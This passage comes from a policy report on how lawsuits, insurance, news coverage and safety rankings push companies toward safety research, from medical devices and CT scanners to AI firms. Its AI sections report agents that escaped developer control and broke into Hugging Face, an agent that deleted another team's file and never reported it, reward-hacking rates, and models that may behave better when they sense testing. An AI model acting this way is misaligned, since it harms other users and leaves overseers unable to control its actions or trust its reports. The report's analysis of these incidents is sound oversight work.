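A company might face lawsuits and launch fewer products for the same reason, such as bad news that scared doctors away from a device. Galasso and Luo therefore used two situations in which the chance of a lawsuit changed for reasons that had little to do with the value of a new product.

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. It normally publishes them, and lawyers search the database for possible cases. From 1999 to 2019, it also let companies report many problems in about 100 product categories through unpublished quarterly summaries. These summaries covered 5.8 million reports. A former head of the FDA had not heard of the program.

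Public reports made a lawsuit more likely, but hidden ones did not. So if two devices had 1,000 reports each, the one with half its reports hidden was less likely to end up in court. Galasso and Luo used these differences to isolate lawsuits that depended on what the public could see, and again found that lawsuits reduced new products. Because companies could choose how much to report through the program, the researchers repeated the analysis using which companies were likely to know about the program instead, and found a similar result.

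The other was a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, *Riegel v. Medtronic*. It protected devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from state-law suits over features the agency had reviewed, usually the design. It did not protect devices that had gone through an easier review, which mainly requires a company to show that its product is similar to an existing one. After the ruling, lawsuits over strictly reviewed devices became less common relative to those over other high-risk devices. Using this change, the researchers again found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products.

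Both experiments support the direction of the effect, but neither estimates its size reliably. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a lawsuit lowers the probability of a new application by between 109 and 353 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate of about 40% comes from the simpler comparison.

Before the 2008 ruling, a lawsuit over a strictly reviewed device lowered the probability of a new application by 12 percentage points. After the ruling, such lawsuits had no effect. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining lawsuits were mostly about manufacturing faults and other matters less related to innovation. In a case about a faulty batch, a new design is little evidence that the old one was defective, so the company has less reason to delay the new design.

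### Who pays, what they earn and what they can change

The studies seem to disagree about whether liability encourages innovation, but they looked at companies and people in very different positions.

| Case | Who faced the liability | What they earned from the product | Could they make it safer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance costs in the 1980s | Manufacturers | Usually enough to keep selling it | Often, by changing the design | More research, except at very high costs |
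| Malpractice limits | Doctors | Fees for treatment | They could choose safer devices | 14% fewer device patents when liability fell |
| Implant materials | Suppliers | A few cents per implant | No, the implant makers designed it | 36% fewer implant patents |
| Mass lawsuits | Device makers | A large part of their business | Yes, but a redesign could count against them | 40% fewer new products, but no fall in patents |

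Liability encouraged research most when the companies that had to pay could reduce the danger and earned enough from the product to stay in the market. DuPont met neither condition. Vaccine makers in the 1970s and 1980s could make their products safer, but they earned so little from them that lawsuits probably drove many of them out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by limiting their liability and setting up a separate system to compensate injured people.

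Companies that fear a future lawsuit may also respond differently from companies already fighting one. A safer design can prevent future claims, but it can't undo claims over products already sold, and it may make those claims harder to defend against. This helps explain how liability can increase research in general while delaying new products during a case. Galasso and Luo suggest that shorter cases would shorten the delay, and stricter rules against using a redesign as evidence might also help.

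Galasso and Luo think something similar to the implant case could happen in AI and robotics, where start-ups may depend on a few large suppliers and go bankrupt if they lose a lawsuit. But a frontier AI company that sells access to its model is in a better position than DuPont was, because it earns money each time a customer uses the model and can retrain the model or add filters. A developer that lets anyone download its model for free is more like DuPont, because it earns little from each use and can't change the copies people already have. If courts held it liable for what others built with its models, it might stop releasing them instead of making them safer.

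Lawsuits may also give AI companies, like device makers, a reason to study a danger but delay fixing it, because a new filter or a retrained model could suggest that the old version was defective. The delay would probably be shorter than seven years, since a company that released no new models for that long would fall far behind its rivals.

The evidence from medical devices is less useful for judging whether liability leads companies to alternative development paths. These studies counted patents and new products, and most of the products were similar enough to existing ones to qualify for the FDA's easier review. A company can often respond to a lawsuit by improving its existing device, which costs less than developing a different kind of treatment and is easier to defend before a judge who trusts familiar designs.

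## Lawsuits against AI companies and the research that followed

Users, authors, non-profits and state governments are suing AI companies over harm to users, copyright and AI agents that escape their developers' control. Companies have often begun safety work soon after a lawsuit, but they may already have planned it before being sued. The lawsuit is more likely to have prompted the work if the company gives it as the reason, a court requires the change, or the company adopts something the plaintiffs specifically asked for.

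### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many of them created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The founders had just returned to Google in a $2.7 billion deal (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Garcia later settled, but many similar lawsuits followed.

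The week Garcia sued, Character.AI added a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line if they mention suicide. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate, more restricted model for users under 18. In October 2025 it said it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats and fund a non-profit AI Safety Lab. The company attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators. Much of the news was about the lawsuits, so they probably contributed. Like Searle when it stopped selling its contraceptive device, Character.AI left a risky market instead of making its product safe enough for it.

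Research that the lawsuits prompted may not last, because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company partly blamed legal costs, but its running costs were a bigger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports, from the chief executive's declaration, that the company spent $10 million a month on computing power in 2025 and that its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. To save money, it had stopped developing its own models and begun adapting models that anyone can download.

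Bankruptcy also limits how much of the harm a company pays for. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If the $20 million were all the money available, creditors would receive less than 40 cents on the dollar on average, and each new damages claim would reduce that further. Dozens of states have told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and age checks (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)).

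### ChatGPT and the Raine case

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him instructions.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Published a trial with the MIT Media Lab in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks; those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it |
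| Early August 2025 | Added reminders to take breaks and said it was developing tools to detect distress |
| August 26, 2025 | Wrote about its safeguards on the day the Raines sued |
| September 2025 | Announced a 120-day plan and work on age prediction, and launched parental controls |
| October 2025 | Updated ChatGPT's default model to handle distress better |
| December 2025 | Offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health |
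| January 2026 | Began using age prediction in ChatGPT |

The first two rows show that OpenAI was already studying emotional dependence and distress. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had planned to share more later, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so now. A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described the work as already underway. By OpenAI's account, the cases changed when it announced its plans, and perhaps how fast it carried them out, but did not start the work.

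The link is stronger for parental controls and age checks, because the Raines had asked the court to order both. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware were also pressing OpenAI. They wrote to the company that the recent deaths were "unacceptable", according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. They had unusual leverage because they were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later said he felt "encouraged" after OpenAI sent Sam Altman and other senior people to discuss the changes, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Nobody can separate the lawsuit's effect from that of the officials' pressure.

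### Distress in long conversations

The hardest research problem was how ChatGPT behaves in long conversations. OpenAI admitted on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. Even if the safeguards didn't weaken, a longer conversation would be more likely to include a harmful reply. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

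OpenAI first responded by sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower models that reason before they answer, because those models had followed safety rules more consistently in its tests. It then retrained the default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

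The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of ChatGPT's answers rated acceptable rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found 39–52% fewer problematic answers than from GPT-4o, the older model in the Raine case. OpenAI chose the tests and published the results, which don't show how many people experienced less harm.

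OpenAI later did more work on long conversations, developing tests that simulate extended discussions of mental health. It also began giving ChatGPT "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI reports that these notes improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases where a user might harm someone else. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes, so the notes don't seem to reduce quality much. The new tests are better evidence of a changed research agenda than the parental controls, which are mainly a product feature.

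Age prediction involves a harder trade-off. ChatGPT uses someone's account and behavior to estimate whether they are under 18, and restricts what they can do if the estimate is that they are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system identifies 90% of them but also misclassifies 5% of the adults. It then restricts 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricts are adults, who may complain or leave. Once OpenAI has decided to use such a system, it therefore has a commercial reason to make it more accurate.

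In a study of medical device makers, companies launched about 40% fewer new products in the affected categories during a mass lawsuit, partly because a safer design could be used as evidence against the old one. Many of the ChatGPT cases are in California, which allows plaintiffs to use a redesign as evidence in strict liability cases, where they don't have to prove negligence. OpenAI nevertheless changed its product within weeks. Updating software is much quicker than redesigning a pacemaker, and waiting would have risked more deaths, more claims and a conflict with the officials reviewing its restructuring. The device makers' extra focus on safety patents ended when the lawsuit did. The ChatGPT cases are ongoing, so it's too early to know whether OpenAI's work on distress will last longer.

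*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14, 2026, eight of them from states. The states argue that OpenAI misled the public about safety, citing in part its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. If courts accept this argument, voluntary promises about research could become partly enforceable through consumer protection law. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully, or make fewer of them.

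### Copyright

Language models sometimes memorize passages from their training data and repeat them word for word. Researchers studied this before the main copyright lawsuits, largely out of concern for privacy. In 2020 a team from Google, OpenAI and several universities got an early OpenAI model to reproduce hundreds of memorized passages, some containing people's contact details. A year later, Google researchers found that removing duplicate text from the training data made models repeat memorized text about a tenth as often. It also made training faster, which gave companies a reason to do it regardless of memorization.

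| Lawsuit | Related change | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, November 2022 | GitHub's coding assistant let users block suggestions that matched public code | None, since the option came five months earlier |
| Music publishers against Anthropic, October 2023 | Anthropic agreed to keep its filters against copying lyrics and apply them to new models | Strong: a court approved the agreement in January 2025 |
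| The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft, December 2023 | OpenAI called word-for-word copying a "rare bug" it was working to eliminate, and licensed more news articles | Weak: it had begun licensing articles before the lawsuit |
| Authors against Anthropic, August 2024 | Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of books | Strong: the settlement required it |

The authors' case also shows that the fear of a lawsuit can change a company's behavior before anyone sues. According to the court's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024, six months before the authors sued, Anthropic hired someone to find another source, and it then bought and scanned millions of printed books. The settlement later cost it about $3,000 for each pirated book, far more than a secondhand copy would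 have cost.

Companies' research depends on what courts penalize. The judge in the authors' case ruled that training on the books Anthropic had bought was lawful but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. The ruling gives companies a reason to buy books, but little reason to stop models from memorizing them as long as a filter keeps memorized passages out of the answers. A Munich court took a stricter view in November 2025, ruling that song lyrics memorized inside OpenAI's models were themselves infringing copies. Under that ruling, a company has to prevent the memorization or pay for a license, even if it filters the answers.

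AI companies could instead train only on text whose owners have given permission. In 2025 the non-profit EleutherAI and its partners released a large collection of openly licensed text, and small models trained on it did about as well as some older models of similar size. Frontier AI companies have bought licenses to add to their data, but none is known to have trained a leading model on licensed text alone. Pressure to do so may be weakening in the United States, where the Justice Department has sided with OpenAI and argued that training on copyrighted works is legal, according to Bot Mutiny.

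### Loss of control

Two lawsuits from November 2026 concern the danger that AI agents will act against their developers' instructions. Both came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

| | Four non-profits | California |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | November 12 | November 16 |
| Against | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | OpenAI |
| Main claim | Developing dangerous AI is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public |
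| Request | An order that stops the companies from developing more advanced models | Orders to end the unsafe practices, penalties, repayment of money and surrender of profits |
| Status in early December | No ruling | No ruling |

It is too early for either lawsuit to have had a visible effect on research. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reply to California lists stronger safeguards, published investigations and a framework for identifying agents that misbehave. But OpenAI took these steps before California sued. Some may have been a response to the state's investigation, which began by September, or to the break-in.

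The penalties could be tiny or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the two entities would owe $400,000 in total, which is less than OpenAI spent on research computing in an average hour of 2024, based on Epoch AI's estimate. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion.

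Court orders could affect research more directly than penalties. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes two requests for such orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued in October want to bar it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values. Both requests resemble technology-forcing standards with an immediate deadline. The eight states' request also lacks a measurable target, because nobody has a reliable test of whether an AI shares human values.

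After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Of these cases, Florida's has come closest to visibly affecting frontier research, but the pause also followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI did not attribute it to Florida.

### Whether the lawsuits reach the right companies

The device studies suggest that lawsuits work best against a company that can fix its product and afford to stay in business. OpenAI can do both, while Character.AI could redesign its chatbots but was losing money on them.

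Google's position in the Garcia case was closer to DuPont's. It had hired Character.AI's founders and could afford to pay damages, but another company ran the chatbots. Developers of downloadable models could face the same problem. If a chatbot company builds its product on someone else's free model and then goes bankrupt, a family with a claim against it may sue the model's developer, as Vitek's patients sued DuPont.

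Lawsuits also work better for some victims than others. A user's family can show a court the conversations, but someone whom a user attacks may have a weaker case. After a mass shooting at Florida State University, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts agree, companies will have more reason to study harm to their users than harm their users do to others.

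Some dangers have no identifiable victim yet. For example, if an untested AI agent slightly raises everyone's risk of a cyberattack, no single person can show much damage. California's attorney general can still sue, because the state's unfair competition law doesn't require the attorney general to find an injured customer. The non-profits, like other private plaintiffs, can use that law only if they have lost money or property. But a state's lawsuit depends on an elected official deciding to bring it, and its penalties have little to do with the size of the danger.

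### How insurance could pass the pressure on

Insurance could make an AI company pay in advance for harm it might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes several ways insurers can reduce harm. They can inspect companies, charge safer ones less, make cover conditional on certain practices, and refuse claims from companies that break the terms. Insurers sometimes fund safety research too. But insurance can also make a company more careless because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard.

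Suppose a heater company has $100 million in assets, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty batch causes $1 billion of fire damage. A testing program would cost $3 million a year and halve that chance. The program would prevent an average of $5 million of damage a year, so it is worth having.

| | What the company saves each year by testing |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.5 million, because it can lose only the $100 million it owns |
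| Full insurance, and the insurer can check the testing | $5 million, through a lower premium |
| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot check | Nothing, because the premium stays the same |

The company pays for the program only in the second case. It also wouldn't buy full insurance voluntarily, because without the testing a fair premium would be $10 million a year, while going uninsured costs the company an average of only $1 million. The government would therefore have to require the insurance, and insurers would have to be able to tell safe companies from unsafe ones.

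Trout reaches a similar conclusion about frontier AI. Insurance could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, and less with small accidents and harm to customers, which lost sales and ordinary liability already discourage. Trout recommends requiring cover only for those catastrophes, ideally from a specialized insurer that the AI companies own jointly. This insurer could pay for research that benefits all of them but that no single company wants to fund for its rivals. Trout would not let a company meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owns, because that would bring in no outside money or scrutiny. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, which did not fund Trout's research.

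The main obstacle is that insurers know least about the risks for which insurance would help most, because there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Critics Trout cites also point to insurers that attracted customers by setting premiums too low, or that encouraged companies to meet requirements only superficially and hide information.

The possible losses may also be too large to insure fully. The non-profits' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, by Platkin LLP, notes that Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers could offer at most $50 billion of cover against a $1 trillion disaster, premiums would reflect only a twentieth of the damage. Even so, insurers with $50 billion at stake would have good reason to inspect the company's safety work.

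## News coverage, audits and rankings

News reports, independent tests and rankings can lead a company to spend more on safety research even if no law changes and nobody sues, mainly by influencing customers, researchers and politicians. Customers who learn of a danger may pay less for the product or buy a safer one. Researchers may avoid joining a company with a bad reputation, or stay only if it takes safety more seriously. Politicians may respond to a scandal with new rules, so a company may prepare for them early, as DuPont did before the treaty on CFCs.

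Customers can strongly affect the choice between two ways of building a product. In the earlier model, the heater company switched to radiators only if it bore more than 90% of the fire damage. Suppose that a newspaper publishes photographs of burned-out living rooms. Earnings from the usual heaters then fall from $100 million to $80 million, and those from radiators rise from $70 million to $80 million. Switching still costs $15 million, so the company now compares

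80 − 60a (usual path) with 80 − 15 − 10a (alternative path)

and switches if its share a is above 0.3. A company that bears 40% of the harm would have kept its usual heaters before the article, but now it changes to radiators. The photographs would have less effect if the heaters burned down only the neighbors' houses, because buyers would have less reason to worry.

### The CT scanner overdoses

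The best evidence that news coverage can change research comes from the case of hospital computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-rays taken from many angles into detailed cross-sections of the body. A chest CT scan uses about 350 times as much radiation as an ordinary chest X-ray.

On October 8, 2009, the FDA warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. The hospital had made the error about a year earlier, when it changed a scanner's settings to give doctors a better view of blood flow. The New York Times ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years.

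Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, examined how scanner manufacturers responded after patients were overexposed to radiation. The case is useful because the law hardly changed. Congress held a hearing but never passed a bill that would have required certification for operators of such machines. The FDA found about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals but concluded that the manufacturers had broken no rules. It did suggest improvements, and it took longer to approve new radiation devices.

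Public opinion changed much more. In a 2002 survey, 3% of patients believed that a CT scan could raise their lifetime risk of cancer, compared with 25% in a separate 2010 survey.

Galasso and Luo studied risk-mitigating technologies, which make an accident less likely or less severe. They compared eight patent categories for such technologies, including shielding and dose control, with 132 categories for other features of radiation scanners. The two groups had followed similar trends before the scandal. From 2010 on, each safety category gained 1.78 patents a year relative to the others, an increase of about 110% over the roughly 1.63 a year it would otherwise have had. Across all eight categories, that comes to roughly 14 extra patents a year.

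Manufacturers may have moved researchers from image quality to safety, which would reduce patenting in the comparison group and exaggerate the effect. Galasso and Luo therefore repeated the analysis using two other comparison groups: MRI and ultrasound machines, and medical implants. The results make the direction of the effect more certain than its size. The estimated rise was between 56% and 87%, but it fell to 36% when they left out every company that had patents in both the safety categories and implants, an exclusion that removed more than half of the safety patents.

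Applications to the FDA for new radiation scanners also rose, by about 30% relative to those for other devices, and most of the increase came from products whose summaries mentioned the radiation dose.

### Small fixes and a shelved method

Many of the new features were small fixes. Scanners began to display the dose, warn the operator when it exceeded a set limit and record it in a standard format. The chief executive of Cedars-Sinai had asked the FDA for some of these changes, and the manufacturers' association later wrote such features into industry standards.

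Manufacturers also developed another way to turn X-ray data into images. For over 30 years, scanners had used filtered back projection, which calculates the image directly from the data. It is fast, but a clear image requires a high radiation dose. Iterative reconstruction instead starts with a guess at what the inside of the body looks like and improves it step by step, which can cut the dose by up to 90%.

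The method was as old as CT. Manufacturers had set it aside in the 1970s because a single cross-section took about 45 minutes to calculate, compared with 30 seconds for filtered back projection. When they revived it, it was still slower, worked less well for some examinations, and gave images an artificial look that, by one estimate, radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to.

GE and Siemens, the two largest manufacturers, nevertheless introduced it in 2010. Toshiba and Philips followed in 2011, and Hitachi in 2015. About half of new CT systems after 2010 offered it as an option. In those years, 38 of the 66 FDA applications that included the method mentioned a dose reduction, and none of the 118 without it did. Siemens and Philips had not made any of the scanners involved in the overdoses, so the scandal affected the research of companies that had done nothing wrong.

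Computers had become much faster since the 1970s, so the method might eventually have returned without the scandal. GE and Siemens also introduced it so quickly that they must have already done much of the research. But two industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that doctors had mainly asked to "see more stuff" until the accidents made safety a priority. The FDA had suggested only small fixes, so its advice doesn't explain the revival. News coverage seems to have made a known but unpopular method worth selling, rather than starting a new line of research.

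Buying patterns support this explanation. High-radiation scans for older patients fell by about 20% relative to other scans, yet hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Manufacturers could therefore profit from fear of their own products. Hospitals wanted safer machines partly to avoid lawsuits, so liability strengthened the effect of the news even though the law had not changed.

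A scandal can also reduce research. In Galasso and Luo's model, people who become more afraid of a product will pay more for safer designs and less for riskier ones. Total research is likely to rise only if much safer designs are technically feasible. If existing products are already about as safe as anyone knows how to make them, fear mainly shrinks the market.

AI models with readable reasoning meet this condition. But a hospital could read the dose on a display and advertise it to patients, while a business that buys access to an AI model can't easily tell how much of the model's reasoning is readable. Without that information, few customers will pay extra for readable reasoning.

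### Tests of face-analysis software

Outsiders can also create pressure by testing products and publishing the results. The best-known example in AI is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii each misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but more than 20% of darker-skinned women.

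Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
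| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved a great deal, and in 2018 all three did better than Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named. However, nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the results don't show whether the named companies improved more than those two. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% in 2017, for example, its software would have improved by about as much as Microsoft's without anyone naming the company.

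The timing suggests that the study influenced the companies. The researchers sent their results to all three in December 2017, and each had released a new version by the following summer. IBM's came out in February 2018, the month the study appeared, so the company had probably begun some of the work before it received the results. Microsoft said that it had collected more varied training photographs and improved its classifier. These were small fixes to existing products, cheap enough for a company to make even though the people its software misclassified were usually not its customers.

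In 2019, IBM also released a collection of about a million photographs of faces to help researchers make such software fairer. It had taken them from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and many of the people in them had never agreed to this use. The research had created a new harm that the original test was not designed to detect.

Amazon initially disputed the second study, arguing that guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying them, which is what police use such software for. That was true, but identification had similar problems. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face-recognition programs. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

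In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped offering theirs to US police. Two years later, Microsoft announced it would withdraw the features that guess a person's gender, age or emotions. So pressure first led Microsoft to improve its facial recognition and later contributed to its decision to withdraw some of the features. Companies' research on bias has declined in recent years, so the attention did not permanently change what they study.

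### The AI Safety Index

Rankings of AI companies cover many more dangers than these early tests did. The best known is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. One area, "existential safety", covers both plans for keeping very powerful AI under control and research on the problem.

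| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

More companies fell than rose between the two editions. Existential safety was also the weakest area in December 2025, when companies received only Ds and Fs for it, according to Fortune (2025). The two editions' grades don't measure exactly the same thing, because the institute added two indicators in July, both about current harms.

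Only Meta's grade rose. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework, but also notes that several companies updated theirs as legal deadlines in the US and Europe approached. Meta's improvement may therefore have more to do with regulation than with the Index, and a better framework doesn't necessarily change what a company's researchers study.

Better safety research raises a company's Index score only slightly. Technical safety research is one of four indicators for existential safety, which is one of six areas. If all areas and indicators counted equally, improving that research by a full letter grade would raise the overall score by 1/24 of a point, or about 0.04, compared with OpenAI's 0.27-point lead over Google DeepMind. The experts choose their own weights, so the real effect could be larger. Still, a company that wanted a better grade would usually find it easier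 to publish a document than to start a research program.

Some of the institute's recommendations concern research. It advises Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as interpretability and the detection of misbehavior, and xAI to build a substantial safety team. It urges the three Chinese companies to do more safety research of their own. If any of them did so and named the Index as a reason, that would be good evidence that rankings can change a research agenda.

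There is no evidence so far that a grade has led any company to start, expand or redirect research, and no company has publicly said that one did. Some companies do seem to care about the result, since five of the eight answered the survey for the December edition and five of the nine answered it for the July edition, although answering a survey takes little effort.

The Index also didn't prevent companies from abandoning more demanding commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models become too dangerous. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the Index, expects more of this. "Corporate self-governance is just in itself inadequate," she says in Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, argues in the same article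 that only binding standards for every company can work. The institute campaigns for such standards, so it isn't a neutral judge of voluntary ones, although the outside experts assign the grades.

### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing rankings of individual models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contains 17 tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons and the manipulation of users. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

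| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The test has only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

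Such numbers could influence customers more directly than a grade for a whole company. A business that wants an agent to manage its files can see that one model cheats in fewer than one run in 100 and another in more than half. It would learn much less from the Index, which ranks Google DeepMind third even though one of Google's models has the worst cheating rate in the table. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the Index doesn't certify how safely a model performs in use.

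The tracker is only a few days old, so it can't yet have changed any company's research. Anthropic had already reduced cheating from 14.1% in Opus 5 to 4.1% in Opus 5.5 before Gray Swan published the ranking. The company had other reasons to do this, since customers don't want an agent that cheats, and Faisal reports that Anthropic's research in August linked cheating during training to more serious misbehavior later. A further drop over the next year would therefore be weak evidence that the tracker had worked. It would be stronger evidence if companies improved faster on the dangers that Gray Swan tests than on similar ones that it doesn't.

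Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data. This makes it harder for a company to prepare a model for the exact questions, but a model might still recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The model's written reasoning could reveal this. But outsiders have fewer ways to check what GPT-6.2 Astra's excellent score means if it needs written reasoning as little as the first version of Astra did.

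The evaluators' independence is another concern. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A company that does this may hesitate to embarrass a large customer. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the science behind their tests.

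### Where scrutiny fails

Companies have the strongest reason to fix whatever outsiders measure. Suppose that heaters tipping over cause 20% of house fires and faulty wiring causes the rest. A consumer magazine can knock over ten heaters in an afternoon, but it would have to run them for years to find out whose wiring fails. If its ranking depends on tipping alone, manufacturers will compete to make better tip-over switches, and even a perfect switch will prevent only a fifth of the fires. AI evaluators are also tempted to test what is easy to measure, and counting how often a model cheats on a short task is much easier than measuring whether it would seek power over several months.

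Public attention may also fade before research is finished. Coverage of CT radiation peaked in 2010, but the rise in safety patents became statistically clear only in 2013. By then the industry had written some safety features into its standards, and hospitals were still buying safer scanners. If customers had also lost interest, manufacturers might have dropped the research once coverage declined.

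In the heater example, the company that bears 40% of the harm switches to radiators after the newspaper article. Suppose public interest then fades, and earnings return to $100 million for the usual heaters and $70 million for radiators. A company that hasn't switched will keep its usual heaters. One that has already switched earns $66 million from radiators after paying for its share of the harm. If going back would cost $15 million, the usual heaters would bring in only $61 million, so the company stays with radiators. Brief scrutiny can therefore have a lasting effect, but only if it continues until the company has made the change. This is a problem for any alternative development path in AI that would take years of research, since new models and scandals draw attention away every few months.

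Outsiders never learn of some harm. The overdoses at Cedars-Sinai continued for many months without the hospital noticing, although radiation is easy to measure. Public rankings of AI models mostly cover released versions, and none would have included the internal test in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using new models internally before doing so widely, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether it had.

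Employees are often the only people who know about such risks early enough to warn anyone. The Index therefore also grades companies on how they treat whistleblowers, and it criticizes Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from speaking badly of the company. Outside scrutiny depends on employees being able to speak, because journalists and evaluators can't investigate risks they don't know about.

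## What OpenAI and its rivals changed after the Hugging Face break-in

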